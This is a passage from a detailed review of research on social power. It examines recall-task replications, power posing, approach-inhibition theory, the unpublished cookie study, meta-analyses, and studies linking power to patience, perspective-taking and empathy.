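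Lammers and colleagues also use this result to argue that the recall task doesn't work through demand effects. Describing eight episodes of power should make the study's purpose especially obvious, yet the people who did this showed the weakest effect. This is a fair point, but tired or irritated people may also be less inclined to give researchers what they want. The longer task ended up with 86 participants, against 116 for the shorter one. That split could be chance, or some people may have given up on the longer task, in which case the groups were no longer comparable.

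The bigger worry is that supporters can use this explanation to excuse any failed replication, by supposing that participants found the memories hard to recall. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance how easy recall must be, and show that it was harder in the samples where the task failed than in those where it worked. They would also need to vary ease without making one task much longer, for example by asking some participants for a recent event and others for one from a particular year long ago.

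On the evidence so far, difficulty of recall doesn't explain the failures well. In the third study by Imada and colleagues, participants answered the same four questions about ease and averaged 5.66 out of 7, about the same as in Lammers and colleagues' first experiment. Recalling power did not raise felt power more among those who found it easy. Ease did change how the groups compared in concern for reputation, but neither power group differed reliably from the control group at any level of ease the researchers checked. If most people find recall easy and two of Lammers and colleagues' own experiments still show no overall effect, we shouldn't expect an ordinary study of disobedience or speeding to find one.

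Results from Schaerer and colleagues are more favorable to the reply. For one of their two samples, they admitted only people who had been a boss, a subordinate and a peer at work, so that everyone had suitable memories. Participants who described a subordinate reported more power than those who described an equal, with a difference of 0.71 in this sample and 0.25 in the other, which was not screened this way. But the samples came from different websites. The question was also about power in the relationship just described, so people who had managed staff may simply have had more power to report.

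### When the powerless account for the gap

Even if the recall task works, most studies have no neutral group and so cannot show whether power or powerlessness caused the effect. Schaerer and colleagues found that researchers attributed the effect to low power in only 6.2% of these studies, far less often than to high power. Of the 74 studies that compared just one power condition with a control group, 71 examined high power and three examined low power.

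Schaerer and colleagues then included all three groups in their own experiments, with 900 people in each sample. Participants described a subordinate, a boss or an equal they had worked with. Half of them rated how likely they would be to speak first with that person in situations such as a brainstorming meeting. In the first sample, the averages were 5.74 with a subordinate, 5.25 with an equal and 4.24 with a boss. About two thirds of the gap between the powerful and the powerless therefore came from people being less willing to speak first with a boss than with an equal. The proportion was the same in the second sample, which the researchers had preregistered. Without the group who described an equal, researchers might have attributed the whole gap to power making people speak up.

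The other participants rated how far they saw the person as a means to an end, for example whether they tended to get in touch only when they needed something. In the first sample, the averages were 4.54 for a subordinate, 3.93 for an equal and 4.43 for a boss. People saw bosses about as instrumentally as subordinates, and both more so than equals. Researchers comparing only high and low power would have found no significant difference and missed the contrast with equals. Schaerer and colleagues explain this contrast by arguing that people enter unequal relationships mainly for what they can get out of them.

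Participants in these experiments said how they would deal with a particular boss, subordinate or colleague, so the results are better evidence about behavior within those relationships than about whether recalling power affects behavior toward strangers. The results also don't establish that powerlessness generally matters more than power. In the third study by Imada and colleagues, most of the change in felt power came from people who recalled having power.

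The choice of control group also affects the answer. Having control participants think about an equal colleague controls for the other groups' thinking about a work relationship, whereas having them think about a trip to the grocery store does not. Some control groups aren't neutral. In Khademi and colleagues' pretest, observers who watched someone else hand out lottery tickets rated their own power at 2.71, slightly below the 2.88 of the receivers who depended on the allocator. Comparing allocators with these observers is therefore much like comparing them with the powerless receivers.

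### Power posing

Power posing is the best-known case of an experimental technique that made people feel more powerful without changing their behavior. But in 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that it did change behavior. In their experiment, 42 people held either expansive postures, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or cramped ones. A couple of minutes in the expansive postures reportedly made people feel more powerful and take more risks, raised their testosterone and lowered their cortisol, a hormone associated with stress.

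Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, repeated the test with 200 people. The expansive poses again made people feel more powerful, but did not affect hormones or risk-taking. Khademi and colleagues write that in later replications, too, only self-reported feelings of power changed. Carney wrote in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real.

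Even the effect on felt power is unreliable. *Embodying Power*, a preregistered experiment with 305 people, found that those who held expansive poses reported feeling less powerful than those who held cramped ones, and that the poses did not affect a gambling decision. Looking straight ahead instead of at the ground did make people more likely to reject a low offer in a hypothetical bargaining game, but this was an effect of gaze, not posture.

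Lammers and colleagues point out that Ranehill's participants held each pose for three minutes instead of one, which might have felt awkward and so reduced their sense of power. But the participants reported feeling more powerful, which doesn't fit this suggestion. A simpler explanation is that people can easily tick a higher number on a questionnaire, especially after standing in a way that makes the study's purpose fairly obvious. Gambling choices and hormone levels are harder to adjust to suit an experimenter. Or the feeling may have been real but too weak to change behavior detectably. Either way, showing that a method makes people report feeling more powerful doesn't show that it can change what they do.

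### Giving participants real power

In a 2015 review, Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis argued that researchers should give participants actual power and observe choices that have consequences. Khademi and colleagues add that participants in a recall task remember very different kinds of power, and that some may have no relevant experience. Experimenters can instead give participants the same real control, without naming it in the instructions. Some role assignments also fail to give participants actual power, because a "manager" whose evaluations affect nobody has no power over anyone.

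Dividing lottery tickets meets the standard, and it made allocators feel far more powerful than observers (5.38 against 2.71 in the pretest). But the allocators had very little power. Each ticket gave a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so an allocator controlled prizes worth fifty cents on average. Allocators also could not keep any tickets, because having money might have affected their later choices about risk. The method is therefore a fair test of whether control over others changes risk-taking, and here it did not. But it cannot show whether people abuse control for their own benefit, because that requires letting participants take something from the people who depend on them, as some experiments with real stakes do.

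## Power and disinhibited behavior

Disinhibition means acting on impulses, wishes or opinions that social pressure would otherwise hold back. An employee who thinks his manager's plan is foolish will often keep quiet, while the manager can call the employee's plan foolish in front of everyone. Approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003, attributes this difference to the rewards and constraints of each position. It has guided most research on power since then.

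### The chain from power to action

According to the theory, people who gain power get more of what they want, such as money, praise and interesting work. They are also freer to act, because fewer people can interfere with them or punish them. This activates the behavioral approach system, the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's term for the processes in the brain that move people toward rewards. They then notice opportunities, feel good, think quickly and act. People who lose power face more threats, punishments and constraints. This activates the behavioral inhibition system, which makes them look out for danger, feel worse, think carefully and hold back. Keltner and colleagues divided this account into twelve predictions.

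| | People with more power | People with less power |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Feel and show more positive emotion | Feel and show more negative emotion |
| Attention | Notice rewards; see others as means to their own ends | Notice threats and punishments; see themselves as means to others' ends |
| Thought | Judge others automatically, by habit and rule of thumb | Judge others deliberately |
| Behavior | Pursue rewards; act more consistently; more often act inappropriately | Hold back |

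The chain starts with rewards and freedom, which don't always go together. A hospital director who receives a bigger budget and a stricter auditor in the same month has more to give out but less freedom to give it as she likes. Keltner and colleagues expected the effects of power to depend on personality, culture, how secure the power is, and accountability, which means having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Their theory therefore doesn't predict that every powerful person will be uninhibited. For example, a director who could lose her post next week would probably be watching for threats, much as her staff do.

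Galinsky and colleagues suggest that people may also learn to associate power with action by growing up in a place where others expect leaders to act and reward them for it. If so, power should make people passive in a culture that punishes leaders for acting. Wei and Jiao found that the link between felt power and approach behavior is stronger in some cultures than in others, which fits this suggestion but doesn't rule out a common biological basis.

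### One act, several explanations

An act is disinhibited only if some social pressure would normally have prevented it. Researchers often call a powerful person's bold act disinhibited, but impulsiveness, assertiveness, and goal pursuit can also produce bold acts. Impulsiveness is acting without thinking first, whether alone or in company. Assertiveness is openly pressing one's wishes or opinions on others, and it can be planned and polite. Goal pursuit is doing what serves an aim, and it often requires restraint, as when a politician stays courteous to a donor she dislikes.

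Suppose a student in a laboratory switches off a fan that is blowing in her face. If she would normally have worried about touching someone else's equipment, she was disinhibited. If she reached for the switch before thinking, she was impulsive. She was being assertive if she wanted the experimenter to know that she wouldn't put up with the draft, and she was pursuing a goal if she just needed to concentrate on her forms. An observer who records only that she switched off the fan can't tell which of these happened.

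In a revised procedure, the experimenter could tell everyone that they can adjust anything in the room. There would then be little social pressure to overcome, so any remaining difference between powerful and powerless participants would have to come from something other than disinhibition. Timing how long people wait before they touch the fan would help identify impulsiveness.

### Blackjack, a fan and a shared pool

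The fan experiment was the second of three that Galinsky and colleagues presented in 2003 as the first direct demonstration that power leads to action. In the first experiment, managers and builders each played a hand of blackjack on a computer before starting their Lego task. They held 16, the dealer was showing a 10, and they had to decide whether to take another card, which would lose the hand at once if it took their total above 21. Taking the card improves a player's odds, but more than two thirds of professional players decline it.

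Of the 13 managers, 12 (92%) took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 builders (58%). Among 17 other people who had no role, 59% took it. This suggests that power made the managers bolder, rather than that lacking power made the builders timid. But the researchers tested the people without a role at a different time and did not randomly assign them to that group, so they may not be comparable with the rest. Nothing in a solitary card game discourages players from taking a card, so the result is evidence of risk-taking or better play, not disinhibition.

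The fan experiment comes closer, because participants could not be sure they had permission to touch the fan. After doing the recall task, 66 undergraduates went to separate rooms, each with a table fan blowing at the chair and a discreetly placed camera. To reinforce the memory, those who had recalled power divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the others guessed how someone else would divide them. Among the 59 people with usable data, 18 of the 26 who had recalled power (69%) moved the fan, turned it off or unplugged it, compared with 14 of the 33 who had recalled powerlessness (42%). There was no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because powerlessness made people put up with a nuisance they would otherwise have removed.

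Galinsky and colleagues also considered whether writing about action had made people more active, since essays about having power described more action than essays about lacking it. This seems unlikely, because among people whose essays described equal amounts of power, those who wrote about more action were less likely to do anything about the fan.

Both results are fragile, however. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The card result would have missed that standard if one more manager had declined the card, and the fan result would have missed it if one fewer person who recalled power had touched the fan.

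In the third experiment, 155 business students recalled a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or what they had done the day before. They then made two decisions about points that counted toward a lottery for $50 restaurant vouchers. In one version, students could take up to 10 points for each decision from a pool they shared with their classmates, and nobody could win a voucher if the pool ran out. In the other, they received 10 points for each decision and could return some, and nobody could win unless the class paid off a shared debt of 1,000 points.

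Across the two versions, students who had recalled power took or gave an average of 6.31 points, compared with 5.39 in the control group and 5.06 among those who had recalled powerlessness. Galinsky and colleagues conclude that power leads to action whether the action helps or harms other people. Their evidence is stronger for actions that help. In the giving version, the averages were 5.38 after recalling power, 4.14 in the control group and 3.84 after recalling powerlessness. In the taking version, they were 7.20, 6.70 and 6.33, and chance could easily explain differences of that size.

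Galinsky and colleagues regard both giving and taking as disinhibited, because taking a lot defies a norm of restraint and giving a lot defies a norm of self-interest. But if greed and generosity both count as disinhibition, almost any increase in activity will seem to confirm the theory. Students would also have produced the same results if recalling power merely made them write larger numbers, since in both versions acting more meant writing a larger number between 0 and 10. Asking some of them how many points they wanted to leave in the pool would have tested this, because a larger number would then have meant more restraint.

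### The cookie study

Nobody can check the most famous study of power and disinhibition, so this account relies on a description by Galinsky and colleagues. Dan Ward and Dacher Keltner gave participants a limited supply of cookies. Those with power ate more than those without, and were more likely to chew with their mouths open and get crumbs on their faces and the table.

Ward and Keltner never published the study. Johnson (2021), in *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, asked users of a question-and-answer site whether the author Michael Lewis had described it accurately in a graduation speech. Other users replied that the experiment took place at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, before 1996. They also said that Keltner had lost contact with Ward, who had the details, and that the data no longer exist. The 2003 paper that set out approach-inhibition theory contains the first published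 description of the study and cites an unpublished manuscript from 1998. A graph in that paper shows powerful men eating fewer cookies than powerless men, which contradicts the paper's text.

Popular accounts of the cookie experiment agree that the leader was greedy, but differ on nearly everything else. Gizmodo's *Cookie-Based Research Suggests Powerful People Are Sloppier Eaters* describes three people who get four cookies while doing a menial task, and attributes the study to a center at Berkeley. Gizmodo's *Being the Boss Means Getting The (Second To) Last Cookie* describes them writing a technical paper and getting five. Keltner has given both numbers. Lewis writes that the group discussed a moral problem and that the leader took the extra cookie with "incredible consistency", but no surviving record could support that claim of consistency. Some such experiment probably happened, but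 without data or a settled procedure it can't show how much power affects manners.

Better evidence comes from a later published experiment, *Legitimacy Crisis?*, whose results users quote in Johnson's thread. Each pair of participants had three cookies to share. On average, those with power ate 1.03 cookies and those without ate 0.68. Most of this difference came from pairs who were not told why one person was in charge. In these pairs, the powerful ate 1.27 cookies and the powerless 0.45, though this comparison includes only about 23 people. When the experimenters gave an explanation, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance.

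This is hard to reconcile with four experiments that Joris Lammers and colleagues published in 2008. *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* reported that powerful people showed more approach than powerless people only when their power was legitimate. If so, leaders whose position had been properly explained should have eaten the most. Both findings may still be right, since people who get no explanation for a role don't necessarily consider it unfair. But approach-inhibition theory alone would not have predicted both.

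### What 432 manuscripts show together

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest test of the theory so far. Its 813 separate samples average about 330 people each, nearly seven times as many as in Galinsky and colleagues' blackjack experiment. Sabey's team tested eight predictions. People with more power should pay more attention to rewards and less to threats, think more automatically and in a less controlled way, feel more positive emotion and less negative emotion, and act in more disinhibited ways and hold back less. The team concluded that the evidence supports the theory well.

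The associations were larger on the approach side. For example, power increased attention to rewards more than it reduced attention to threats, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business article. Wei and Jiao's earlier meta-analysis, which covered only behavior, found the same pattern for felt power, although its links to approach and inhibition were both modest.

The larger approach effects show that power is more closely tied to how much people go after what they want than to how much they hold back. The W. P. Carey School of Business article takes them to mean that feeling powerful pushes people toward action more strongly than feeling powerless pushes them toward caution. But the correlation between power and boldness covers everyone from the least powerful to the most, and it could be just as large if powerlessness made people less bold and power had no effect of its own, so it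 doesn't show that promotion changes people more than demotion. In the experiments by Schaerer and colleagues, about two thirds of the difference in willingness to speak first came from having a boss.

Sabey's team also estimated how much attention, thought and emotion explain the link between power and behavior. The usual method is to multiply two associations. In a hypothetical example, if people with one standard deviation more power felt 0.3 standard deviations more positive emotion, and each standard deviation of positive emotion went with 0.4 standard deviations more bold action, the indirect effect through emotion would be 0.12. In the actual data, emotion accounted for most of the indirect effect. People with power reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it reported more fear, nervousness and distress. Sabey says researchers had previously thought power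 mainly affected how people think.

Emotion may not cause this much of the behavior. Temperament could produce the same pattern. In the German sample that Körner and colleagues studied, people who felt powerful tended to be low in neuroticism, which is a tendency to feel bad. A cheerful, confident temperament may lead people both to feel powerful and to act boldly, without either causing the other. Acting boldly may also cause the feelings, because people who speak up and get their way are likely to feel happy and powerful afterwards. Finally, most people can say on a questionnaire whether they feel proud or nervous, but automatic thinking is much harder to measure, and a noisy measure makes any link look weaker than it is.

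Random assignment addresses the problem of temperament, and some experiments that used it suggest that emotion plays a smaller role. In the third experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, recalling power did not significantly change students' mood, and controlling for mood barely changed the effect on their decisions. This was a weak test, because students answered only one question about mood, after making their decisions. But Rinderknecht's online workers also did not feel the expected positive emotion after recalling power. Sabey's result is good evidence that power, emotion and bold behavior are correlated, but weaker evidence that power makes people act boldly by making them feel good.

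The samples in the meta-analysis average more than 300 people, so much of the evidence for the theory must come from studies larger than recall tasks with a few dozen students each. The failed replications therefore don't undermine all of it. A recall task that fails to make anyone feel powerful doesn't refute a survey of employees. But the survey can't show that power causes the behavior rather than merely accompanying it, which the experiment was supposed to do.

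Pooling many studies also can't make up for failed experiments that were never published. When Cusack and colleagues added the original golf and darts data to their own, their estimate of the effect roughly doubled. Statisticians can correct for missing studies, but every correction depends on assumptions about which results researchers left unpublished. Averaging only the preregistered experiments would be a more convincing check. If power still made people bolder in those, the failure of particular experiments would matter much less.

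Sabey also treats helping differently from Wei and Jiao. Following the theory, Wei and Jiao classed helping as inhibited behavior, so a finding that managers help more than their staff would count against the theory. The W. P. Carey School of Business article lists helping, along with speaking up, among the good things power encourages. Sabey explains this by comparing power to caffeine that strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. On that view, one would expect managers to help more than their staff. A large average could show that the theory is right about such acts only if researchers agreed in advance on which ones count as approach.

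### Self-control and patience

Even if power makes people think automatically and act without inhibition, they may still have good self-control, because disinhibition means ignoring pressure from other people, while self-control means resisting one's own impulses. An executive can interrupt everyone at a meeting and then keep to a strict diet at lunch. Evidence that powerful people control themselves well therefore counts against the idea that power makes people impulsive, but not necessarily against the idea that it frees them from social pressure.

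One series of experiments suggests that leaders ration their self-control. They made little effort at tasks they considered beneath them, and did badly as a result. The researchers also tested leaders in a state of ego depletion, the supposed weakening of self-control after earlier use. These leaders worked hard at every task without first judging whether it deserved their effort. They sometimes did better than leaders who weren't depleted, but their performance dropped more afterwards. Large replications have found little sign of ego depletion in general, so the results for depleted leaders need particular caution. The finding that leaders put less effort into tasks they consider beneath them does not depend on ego depletion.

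Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call temporal discounting. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Are Looking Out For Their Future Selves*, Priyanka Joshi and Nathanael Fast used choices such as $120 today or $154 in a year to test whether power reduces this discounting. Waiting earns a 28% return, far more than a savings account pays, yet many people take the $120.

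In the first of four studies in Joshi and Fast's *Power and reduced temporal discounting*, people randomly assigned to be team managers discounted future rewards less than people assigned to be workers. In the next two, priming power had the same effect for both money and other rewards, and participants who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient. In the fourth, people who felt more powerful at work had larger lifetime savings. *Do the powerful discount the future less* supports the same conclusion with an experiment and a survey of employees, and a study of Han and Tibetan participants in China. It adds that the link may depend on people's optimism, their frustration and their *danbo*, an indifference to fame and wealth.

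Approach-inhibition theory makes no clear prediction here. Someone who pays more attention to rewards may prefer the later $154 because it is more, or the $120 because it is available now. Automatic thinking would seem to favor the immediate money. If power does make people patient, at least some powerful people either deliberate more than the theory implies or are so confident about the future that waiting feels safe.

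The effect is disputed, and *Does Power Reduce Temporal Discounting?* is a published commentary on Joshi and Fast's claim. Their first study compared managers with workers, so it can't show whether power made people patient or subordination made them impatient. The next two relied on priming, which often fails to make people feel powerful. In the savings result, the causation could run the other way, because somebody with a year's salary in the bank can risk disagreeing with the boss and may feel more powerful as a result. A preregistered experiment with real roles, a neutral group and real payments a year later would be a much stronger test.

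Two more experiments suggested that power can make people hesitate. Students read ten facts about an employee called Bob. For some students, the facts were all favorable in the first experiment and all unfavorable in the second. For others, they were evenly mixed. The students then did the recall task and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to put off deciding whether to promote Bob (in the first experiment) or fire him (in the second). When the facts were mixed, those who had recalled power wanted to delay more than those who had recalled powerlessness (6.25 against 5.23) and took 0.8 seconds longer to decide. The researchers proposed that power makes people trust their own reactions, including their doubts.

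FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in the same online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, and records it as failed. The original experiments didn't clearly show the usual effect of power on action either. When all the facts about Bob pointed the same way, students who had recalled power were slightly less inclined to delay (3.35 against 3.95) and decided a quarter of a second faster, but both differences could have been due to chance.

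## Power, empathy and perspective-taking

Approach-inhibition theory predicts that powerful people see others as means to their ends, which would give them little reason to care what those people think or feel. Popular accounts often claim that power destroys empathy, but "empathy" can refer to at least four things. Suppose a manager tells an employee that she is cancelling his project. She may work out that he doesn't yet know his team is moving to another city. She may notice that he is upset even though he is smiling. She may feel sorry for him and want to help. Her face may also tense involuntarily when his does.

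Vongas, Al Hajj and Fiset note in *Leader emergence and affective empathy* (2020) that most researchers now divide empathy into thinking about others, sharing their feelings and caring about them. People can do one of these without the others. A con artist, for example, may read his victims' feelings accurately without caring about them. Vongas and his colleagues also distinguish compassion, which makes a person want to relieve someone's suffering, from personal distress, which is discomfort at witnessing it. Someone in distress may be more interested in feeling better than in helping.

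### Working out what others know

The best-known evidence is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a 2006 set of experiments by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee and colleagues. In one experiment, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that looks right to the person drawing it looks backward to anyone facing them. Participants whom the researchers had led to feel powerful were more likely to draw the E from their own point of view than those led to feel powerless. Nearly anyone could draw the letter for a viewer if asked, so the task measures whether people think of a viewer without prompting.

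In another experiment, 42 students did the recall task and then imagined that they and a colleague had eaten a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. In the scenario, the colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. The average was 3.74 among those who had recalled having power and 4.84 among those who had recalled lacking it, an effect size of 0.77. Power seemed to have made people forget that the friend didn't know what they knew.

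*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. The average rating was 3.75 among people who recalled having power and 3.80 among those who recalled being powerless, an effect size of 0.03 (95% confidence interval -0.04 to 0.10). The high-power average was almost the same as in the original experiment, but the low-power average was more than a point lower, so the original gap depended on unusually high ratings from about 21 people who had recalled being powerless.

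The weight each result deserves depends on what size of effect the study could detect. The standard error of d, which is how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, is roughly the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of people in each group. An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. A study has an 80% chance of producing such an estimate if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

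| | Original experiment | Many Labs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | about 21 | about 1,485 |
| Standard error of d | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Smallest observed d that would be significant | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Smallest true d with an 80% chance of detection | about 0.9 | about 0.1 |
| Observed d | 0.77 | 0.03 |

If the true effect were 0.10, the highest value in the larger study's confidence interval, an experiment with 42 people would find a significant difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no effect. Any significant estimate would be at least six times as large as the true effect, because no estimate below 0.62 would be significant.

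In the larger study, only one of the 21 samples produced a significant difference in the predicted direction. Participants did the restaurant task as one of up to ten short studies in the same session, which may have tired or distracted them. But Ebersole and colleagues asked the original researchers for advice on the procedure, and people who wrote longer essays about power did not show a larger effect.

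A better objection is that the recall task raises felt power only a little. If it produced the same difference in felt power here as in the experiment by Körner and colleagues, 0.34 standard deviations, then an effect of up to 0.10 on perspective-taking would mean that a full standard deviation of felt power could change perspective-taking by about 0.3. The large study therefore shows that remembering power for a few minutes barely affects how people judge what a stranger knows, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years in charge.

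*Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, FORRT's entry on the 2006 experiments in the online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat them. The forehead experiment may hold up better than the restaurant one, but that isn't a safe assumption, because the same team ran both and used the same kind of brief exercise.

### Reading emotions

Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013) define "empathic accuracy" as the ability to judge a partner's feelings and thoughts correctly. Some studies test it with photographs of faces or recordings of voices for which the researchers have the correct answers. In others, two people talk, and the researchers compare one person's guesses with what the other reports having felt.

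Studies conflict on whether power makes people worse at reading others' emotions. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) cites the 2006 experiments and a later study of tone of voice as evidence that powerful people recognize emotions less accurately. It also cites two papers with conflicting evidence. Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues reported in 2009 that power made people more sensitive to others, and Stéphane Côté and colleagues reported in 2011 that power strengthened the link between caring about others and reading them accurately. If the 2011 finding is right, a boss who already cares about her staff may understand them better as she gains power, while an indifferent boss may not.

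Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu pooled the evidence on power, dominance and status in a 2015 meta-analysis. According to Ma and colleagues, the average correlation with accuracy was only 0.07. If both measures follow bell curves, about 52 of every 100 people with above-average power would also be above average at reading emotions, compared with 50 by chance.

The results behind that average differed between some kinds of study. People whom experimenters put in a higher position remembered what others had said better than people in a lower position did. People with dominant personalities were neither better nor worse overall at reading emotions, but those with a responsible, considerate style of dominance did better than others, and those with an aggressive, self-centered style did worse.

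Only one group of experiments suggested that a higher position makes people worse at reading others. Participants in high and low positions talked face to face, and those in high positions guessed their partners' feelings less accurately. Hall and her colleagues doubted this result because of problems with the methods. One difficulty with any such comparison is that an employee may hide his annoyance from his boss, while the boss freely shows hers. The boss will then score worse even if she is just as good at reading faces, because he shows her less.

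Findings on social class also conflict. Michael Kraus, Stéphane Côté and Dacher Keltner reported in 2010 that people of lower social class read emotions more accurately, but the meta-analysis found that people of higher socioeconomic status scored better on standard tests. Some writers treat the 2010 finding as evidence about power.

Researchers would learn little about power by settling which result is right, because a person's class doesn't show whether anyone depends on them. Class also partly reflects education, which may improve scores on a test that requires choosing between words such as "irritated" and "contemptuous". And class usually shapes people from childhood, so a study of it can't show how a promotion changes someone who has already learned to read faces.

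### Feeling concern

A boss may see that an employee is miserable and still feel nothing. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) tested whether this is more common among people who feel powerful. They paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex, seated about two feet apart. Each student spent about five minutes describing an event that had caused them great emotional pain, while the other listened and could ask questions. The students had already completed the eight-statement Sense of Power scale, and electrodes recorded their heartbeats.

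Among listeners who felt less powerful, those whose partners were more distressed reported more distress themselves (a standardized slope of 0.36) and more compassion (0.31). Among listeners who felt more powerful, the slopes were -0.02 for distress and -0.19 for compassion, and neither differed reliably from zero. Two raters who knew nothing about the participants judged that the more powerful listeners had heard somewhat more intense stories, so the difference was not due to their hearing milder ones.

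The heart recordings suggest that listeners who felt powerful were keeping themselves calm. Heart rate varies slightly with breathing, and this variation tends to increase when people control their emotions. It increased with the partner's distress among listeners who felt powerful, but not among the others.

Van Kleef and colleagues considered whether mood, a failure to notice distress, or a lack of interest in the partner could explain their results. Listeners who felt powerful did start the conversation in a better mood, but controlling for this did not weaken the results. They noticed their partners' distress about as well as other listeners did. The correlation between a partner's reported distress and the listener's estimate of it was 0.22 in the more powerful half of the sample and 0.24 in the less powerful half. Listeners who felt powerful also reported less interest in becoming friends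 with their partners, and people with less interest felt less distress and compassion. Once the researchers controlled for this interest, a partner's distress no longer predicted the reactions of listeners who felt less powerful.

The study is good evidence that people who feel powerful respond less to a stranger's pain, but weaker evidence for why. With about 59 people in each half, the study could have missed a true difference of 0.3 between the two correlations by chance, so listeners who felt powerful may have been somewhat worse at noticing distress. Students also reported their interest in friendship after the conversations, so compassion for the speaker may have caused that interest instead of resulting from it.

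The study also doesn't show that feeling powerful reduced anyone's compassion, because the researchers measured how powerful people felt and did not assign them power. People who feel powerful tend to be less anxious, and may be harder to upset whatever their position. Neither student in a pair had any control over the other, so the results don't show how a boss reacts to the suffering of someone she could help or fire.

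Woltin, Corneille and colleagues (2011), in *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, assigned participants at random. They argued that lacking power makes people think in more detail, which helps them feel for others. In one experiment, 36 men filled in the missing letters of words and then rated statements about their concern for other people. Many of the words related to power for one group and to powerlessness for the other. Average concern was 3.47 out of 5 in the power group and 3.89 in the powerlessness group (d = 0.80). The word task came from a 2009 paper by Schmid Mast and colleagues, which had reported that power made people more sensitive to others.

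A second experiment used the recall task with 41 people. The averages were 3.83 after recalling power and 4.02 after recalling powerlessness. Woltin and colleagues report that chance alone would produce a difference this large only 2% of the time, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 29%, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. If the averages are right, the second experiment doesn't support the first.

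FORRT's entry *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* reports that a preregistered 2025 replication by Cummins found no significant difference between 136 people in the powerful condition and 129 in the powerless condition. The replication had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.34 and would almost certainly have detected the original 0.80.

The newest result is far larger than any of these and harder to believe. Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, gave 146 students the recall task and then asked how sensitive they felt to others' emotions right then. The average was 4.14 out of 7 after recalling power and 5.33 after recalling powerlessness, an effect size of 1.45. But the two groups differed in felt power by only 0.55 standard deviations. Even if empathy were perfectly correlated with felt power, that could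 explain an empathy difference of only 0.55 standard deviations.

Something else must have produced most of the gap. Describing a time when someone else controlled you may bring back strong feelings, which may well lead you to report being sensitive to emotions. The students had also just answered four questions about how powerful they felt, which may have revealed the purpose of the study. And Guo and Yun had no neutral group, so the gap may come from powerlessness raising empathy rather than power lowering it.

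All these studies asked people what they felt, and none recorded whether they did anything to help. Feeling less distress may be useful in some jobs. A hospital director who breaks down at every patient's story will make worse decisions than one who stays calm and still wants the patients to recover. But in the conversations van Kleef and colleagues studied, listeners who felt powerful also responded with less compassion, which is harder to defend as professional calm.

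### Mirroring other people

When people watch someone move, the parts of their own brains that control the same movement become more active. Psychologists call this motor resonance, and some regard it as a basic part of empathy. Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi tested whether power weakens it in *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014). Participants did the recall task, and a neutral group wrote about the day before. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, while the researchers stimulated the brain's movement area with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly it responded. Resonance was weaker in people who had recalled power than in those who had recalled powerlessness.

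The experiment involved power, not money, although a student newspaper, The Varsity, covered it under the headline *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014). According to the article, scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more people. The result is also narrower than the headline suggests. Someone whose brain responds less to a hand squeezing a ball doesn't necessarily care less about the other person, and the researchers didn't test whether participants with less resonance were also less kind.

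The later experiment by Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring concern for others, because it used pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. Thirty-eight students did the recall task, then viewed painful and harmless pictures while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Painful pictures produced larger brain responses than harmless ones, and recalling power did not reduce this difference. Students who recalled power also rated the painful pictures as no less painful than the other students did (5.94 versus 5.60 on a nine-point scale).

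The one apparent effect of power was a stronger early visual response to both kinds of picture. The evidence for this effect is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time and the researchers chose this way of measuring the response after seeing the data. The experiment is also weak evidence that power has no effect on responses to pain, because with 19 people in each group it could reliably detect only very large effects. It measured a different brain response to different pictures than the ball-squeezing study did, so it was not a repeat of that study. It is still unclear whether power affects mirroring.

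### Why the powerful might pay less attention

Joe Magee and Pamela Smith proposed the social distance theory of power in 2013. It explains why powerful people might attend less to others without assuming that they have become less able to. The theory starts from the premise that the less powerful person needs the other more. A junior lawyer needs the senior partner's approval to be promoted, while the partner could replace the junior within weeks. The junior therefore has more reason to seek a close relationship, and the partner feels more distant than the junior does.

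According to the theory, people also think more abstractly about others who feel distant to them. The partner may think of "the associates" as a group, while the junior knows that the partner is irritable before lunch and hates long emails. The partner puts less effort into working out what the junior thinks and reacts less to the junior's feelings.

This theory predicts that empathy will vary with how much the powerful person depends on someone, rather than decline toward everyone. The same partner would pay close attention to a client who brings in half the firm's income, because she depends on that client. She would also become more attentive to the junior if only he understood an important case. If she were equally inattentive to everyone after a promotion, the theory would be wrong or at least incomplete.

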